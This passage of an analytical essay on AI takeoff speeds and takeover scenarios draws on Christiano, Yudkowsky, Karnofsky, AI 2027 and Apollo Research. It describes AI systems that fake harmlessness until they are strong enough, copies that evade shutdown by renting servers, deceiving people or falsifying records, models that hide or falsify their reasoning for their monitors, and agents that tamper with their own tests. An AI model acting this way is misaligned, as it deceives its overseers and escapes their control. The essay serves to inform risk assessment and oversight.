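Even the occupation question concerned only what machines could do. Reaching Christiano's world would also require time for people to hand over the work, and estimates of that time vary as much as the forecasts of ability. Cotra allows a couple of years inside the AI industry. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. By one reader's account, he also thought there was about an even chance that AI would actually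 be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point.

Narayanan thinks such a world is decades away. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real work inside real organisations. Data from such work takes time to collect, and few organisations want to use a system while it is still making its early mistakes.

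If AI became able to do all office work in 2028, AI systems might be running most of it by 2030, by 2038 or after 2050, depending on whose estimate of the delay in adoption is right. For anyone who expects AI to reach that point soon, the date of Christiano's world depends much more on how fast AI is adopted than on how fast it improves.

### Software

Software will probably match his description first. AI may already write most of the world's new code, and if not, it should within a year or two on the present trend. Agents can now often complete enormous programming tasks when the result is easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. That condition matters because it is much harder to test whether a new product is what customers want than whether a program reproduces the output of an older one.

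Running software, as opposed to writing it, means deciding what to build and what to release. Agents at the leading AI companies could plausibly be making most of those decisions by 2028 to 2030, roughly in line with Cotra's intervals and the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast automated coding by estimating how much AI speeds up programmers and how quickly that gain doubles. Banks and hospitals will take longer, since many depend on old systems and need a person to be accountable for every change.

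### Office work

The evidence on office work fits less well with the shortest forecasts. The best models complete about a fifth of a varied set of freelance projects to a professional standard, and no model in a November test met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task.

An Epoch AI researcher had earlier forecast when AI would be able to do parts of the researcher's own job, counting a task as done only if the result was good enough to use. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of being able to copy a finished article, footnotes included, from Google Docs to two websites by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. These odds are cautious for a chore, and newer models may have made them out of date. Even if AI could do the listed tasks by early 2029, the researcher didn't expect to have lost the job by then.

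However, the share of freelance projects that AI completes has risen about eightfold in a year, so the gap could close fast. If it does, AI could be able to do most office work around 2030, and a reasonable guess is that AI systems would run much of it sometime in the 2030s. Law and medicine would follow in the late 2030s or after, because their rules require a person to take responsibility.

### Physical work

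Physical work will take longest to automate fully, and Lee's estimate of 50 years is credible for the last stages. Even Cotra's ten-year timeline would require robot production to grow very fast without interruption.

But Christiano's scenario requires AI systems to design and operate factories and warehouses, which mostly means making decisions. Staff at Amazon's warehouse in Kent already follow instructions from software on what to pick and where to find it, and a better model could take over the site manager's decisions without any new robots. AI systems could therefore run many large warehouses and factories in the 2030s, soon after they become good at office work, while people still do much of the lifting and nearly all the repairs.

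## Could a takeover come before AI is widely deployed?

A takeover could come before wide deployment if one company built AI far more capable than today's and the rest of the economy had not yet adopted it. Christiano expects broad deployment to come first, and AI revenue has grown at least as fast as he predicted. But AI companies now use their strongest models to build the next ones, sometimes months before anyone outside can use them. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to take over from inside a company, though it would need more skill than one that already ran the power stations and the army.

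### Slow and fast takeoff

Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement over takeoff speed is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. He thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He expected AI slightly weaker than an overwhelmingly powerful system to make economies and armies grow almost as fast as that system would.

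He also defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling it in four would take growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with Christiano in a long exchange in 2021, which Scott Alexander summarises in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay roughly normal until very near the end, partly because of regulation. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because most of the delay comes from approval. He thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

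Another reason is deception. Alexander imagines an AI system whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. If the system needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. Economists would see disappointing growth that year, and then a catastrophe would follow.

Yudkowsky also thinks the decisive advance may be a new kind of thing rather than a better version of an old one. The Wright brothers' rivals didn't have planes that flew 80% as well as theirs. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but far less than 80% of humanity's effect on the world.

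Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change could unlock a large ability that had gone unused. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, and would quickly find any easy change that made their products ten times better. He persuaded Alexander that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't carry much weight.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky thinks past growth is a poor guide to future growth once AI starts improving itself, while Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. METR's estimate that AI was making Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026 supports Christiano. However, the speed-up came while AI was still running very little outside software and trading, which fits Yudkowsky's order of events better.

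Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled the transition, takes a position between these two views. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep. If Davidson is right, a broadly automated economy might exist only briefly before AI became capable enough to take over without relying on it.

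### The revenue test

In 2023 Christiano suggested using AI's revenue as evidence of how fast takeoff will be. AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive if takeoff is slow, and less if it is fast, though it's unclear how much less. For a fast takeoff, Christiano supposed that the figure could be anywhere from $10 million, roughly what a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely.

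That range contains six tenfold steps. He guessed that large, general AI models would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up from $10 million. Someone who expected a fast takeoff should have given only a two-thirds chance that revenue would get that far first. Someone who expected a slow one should have been certain of it. The evidence therefore favoured slow takeoff by 1 to ⅔, or 3 to 2. If revenue has reached *R* dollars a year, the general formula is

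odds in favour of slow takeoff = 1 ÷ (1 − log₁₀(*R* ÷ 10⁷) ÷ 6)

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion a year by August 2026, according to You and Bye, and is now about $150 billion if both companies' sales are counted using Anthropic's method.

| Yearly AI revenue | Share of the range used up | Odds in favour of slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2023) | 33% | 1.5 to 1 |
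| $100 billion (August 2026) | 67% | 3 to 1 |
| $150 billion (late 2026) | 70% | 3.3 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 to 1 |

Someone who started with even odds would now put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 23%. Extending the assumed range to $100 trillion, as Christiano later allowed, would raise that to about 29%, or odds of 2.5 to 1 against.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that his belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about this revenue. He doesn't regard language models as early versions of the AI he worries about, so they could earn a little or a lot before it arrives. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict how quickly tritium decays. He added that translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so anyone could have foreseen that AI would earn more than $1 billion.

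Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect that weaker AI won't transform the world first. Some level of AI revenue must therefore be evidence against a fast takeoff, even if that level is in the trillions.

Both are partly right. Present revenue is evidence against people who expected AI to stay a curiosity until the breakthrough, but hardly against those who expected it to become as important as the internet before the breakthrough, because their view is compatible with several trillion dollars of revenue.

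### Growth can be a misleading guide

Christiano has become less confident that takeoff will be slow by his own definition. In 2018 he put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, and he later raised it to 40–50% in a comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. That post argues that AI could grow steadily for years and barely affect total output until it was almost as large as the rest of the economy.

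His comment uses a simple model in which AI replaces people perfectly, so total output is AI's output plus human output. The table extends the model to several growth rates, assuming human output grows 3% a year.

| AI output each year | AI output when the economy starts its first one-year doubling | Growth of the economy over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 2.5 | About twice human output | 3.1-fold | Slow |
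| Triples | About equal to human output | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| Quadruples | About half of human output | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| Multiplies by 10 | About an eighth of human output | 1.3-fold | Fast |

If AI output quadrupled every year when AI already produced half as much as humanity, the takeoff would still count as fast. AI would be widely deployed in that economy, so a fast takeoff by this definition doesn't rule out broad deployment. Nearly all of Christiano's 40–50% probability of a fast takeoff was for cases close to the boundary, and he gave under 10% to a sudden leap.

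Recent revenue growth has been on both sides of the boundary. Revenue grew more than fourfold in 2025. The total has since risen from $105 billion in August to $131 billion, a slower pace of about 2.5-fold a year, though each company counts sales in its own way. Christiano also named several things that the model leaves out. People and AI may produce more together than separately, and new computers take time to build, both of which would slow takeoff. AI systems might also work mostly on improving AI, which would speed it up.

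In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come when a company starts using a dangerous system, or even when it finishes training one. Economic growth might speed up only after that point, because a company may need years to put AI to work across an industry, while a hostile system might need much less time to neutralise its opponents.

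Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until about 1850. Someone watching only output would have missed the change in who held power. Kokotajlo warns against relying much on this comparison, and the conquests did take two centuries. Christiano wasn't convinced when they discussed it. He expects companies to develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so growth would rise before the point of no return.

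### A large population of copies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems might not need important jobs to take over if there were enough of them. He assumes the AI can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, but is no cleverer than people.

Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers used for training can afterwards run many copies. Karnofsky used Ajeya Cotra's estimates that training takes about 10³⁰ operations and each copy uses about 10¹⁴ a second, or 3 × 10²¹ a year. At those rates, the computing used for training would run roughly 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

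Karnofsky expects copies of an AI system to avoid being switched off by finding computers that nobody will disconnect. They might pay people to rent servers for them, trick people into doing so, or falsify a company's records so that its data centre seemed to be doing its normal work. Wide deployment would help the copies by giving them robots and weapons. But he thinks a world with few AI systems could be even more dangerous, since a system that copied itself would have little competition for computing power.

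Estimates for the near future are smaller. *AI 2027* imagined that its leading company's new data centres could train a model with 10²⁸ operations, and at that scale the same calculation gives about 3 million copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also expects that by about 2027 a developer could run millions of copies on its training computers. He thinks each could work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at ten times human speed could do the work of 10 million people, though they would often have to wait for the outside world to respond.

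In 2022 a critic of Karnofsky's argument doubted that anyone could put so many workers to use so quickly. A manager who suddenly received a million new staff would first have to decide what each would do and who would report to whom. Inventions would also need factories, trials and approval before they earned much. Running 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, so a government would probably have to pay for the project and would want military results.

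These objections complicate the scenario but don't clearly make it less dangerous. The critic noted that a secret military laboratory, with its own power supply and protection against missiles, would be an ideal base for AI systems trying to avoid shutdown. The critic also thought takeover remained plausible with far fewer copies. The attack on Hugging Face slightly weakens the point about management, because about 1,200 agents organised themselves within days, if clumsily.

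### Winning the trust of one company

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a takeover that starts with AI research. They wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they say much of it is guesswork.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 has sped up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. OpenBrain tells the public less because it considers such models dangerous, so outsiders learn about each new advance after a longer delay. In late 2027, a later model, Agent-4, takes over the research completely and builds a successor, Agent-5, which serves goals nobody intended.

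In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any human by December 2027, and the leaders of the government and of the company that built it defer to it. AI is widely deployed after that, because the people who trust Agent-5 give it the resources it asks for. In 2030 one of its successors kills off humanity. Things go better in the scenario's other ending.

The main difference from Christiano's scenario is the order of events. His AI systems can take over because millions of separate decisions have already put them in important positions. Agent-5 only has to convince a few people, who can then give it those positions all at once.

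The early part of the story has held up fairly well. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is similar in size to the one in the story and came somewhat later, though METR measured test scores, not algorithms. There is much less evidence for the later steps. Faster research doesn't show that a model would acquire hidden goals and pass them on, or that political leaders would trust it with so much.

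### Models that stay inside

Internal deployment means that a company makes an AI system available only within its own organisation. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that hardly anyone was governing this practice. A company may give an internal model fewer safeguards and more permissions than a public one, and use it for especially valuable work such as AI research.

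They were most concerned about two outcomes. A company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, to build or test its successors. Or, without outsiders noticing, a company might use AI to gain enough power to threaten democracy, even if the AI did exactly what it was told.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, argues that a misaligned model which automates AI research will shape the goals of the models that follow. By the time a company considers releasing a successor that could take over, the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, influence the decision or escape. Testing models only before public release would therefore be too late.

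The post concludes that companies shouldn't delay a model's public release unless they also slow its development and internal use. Anthropic started using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. During such a gap, outside researchers can't study the most advanced model, and governments may not realise what it can do. If a model is close to automating AI research, the post suggests that the company release it to the public before using it for that research.

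That policy would have serious drawbacks. Criminals could use the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rival companies could use them to speed up their own research, which the post considers perhaps the biggest drawback. The post also concedes that a model needs less ability to take over after a public release than from inside a company, so a release can make a takeover easier even as it makes the danger more visible. The case for early release is strongest when a model is still too weak to take over, which the post judges was true of Mythos.

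The gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they release has since become more obvious. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agents and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic says it trains many experimental versions that it never intends to sell, so this alone isn't a sign of danger. It is more worrying that the company was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

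In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer thought their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were hard to contain in tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones.

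The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the models, so it's hard to judge how serious the problems are. But Anthropic's public reply supports part of the concern. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. A delayed release wouldn't reduce the risk described in *AI 2027* if the company kept using the model for research in the meantime.

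### What people might notice, and where they could act

If AI spreads through the economy first, many people should see early failures, such as falsified accounts or agents that tamper with their own tests. Alexander points out that a slow takeoff would leave time to study weaker systems and involve governments. But each bank, hospital and army would have to decide for itself how much to hand over to AI, so laws and industry standards would matter more than any one company's caution.

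A growing population of AI copies would leave traces, including unexplained use of computing power, rented servers with unclear owners, and money moving to unrecognised accounts. Cloud providers and data centre operators are in the best position to find these traces, but they would have to act early, while most of the copies were still in a few places. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because people in revolutions often go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

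In the *AI 2027* route, the economy could look normal until it was too late to stop a takeover. The warning signs would be inside the company: how much AI speeds up research, whether safety tests still distinguish one model from the next, and whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does. These signs might be small, since Yudkowsky argues that a system able to hide 95% of its intentions would probably wait until it could hide all of them. Safeguards would therefore need to be in place before a company lets AI run its research. Stix and colleagues recommend testing models for scheming before staff start using them, restricting who can use the strongest ones, and reporting their abilities to the government. They reviewed more than 20 laws and proposals and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use, so regulators may already have some of the authority they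 need.

Acting inside a company is easier in one respect, because a few executives can stop a project without needing agreement across a whole economy. But those executives also have the most to lose from stopping, and some employees told Mills they feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a warning can come from inside a company before AI is widely deployed, since most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model. But outsiders learned about it largely because the agents attacked another company. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's computers, the public would have depended on OpenAI to find and disclose the problem.
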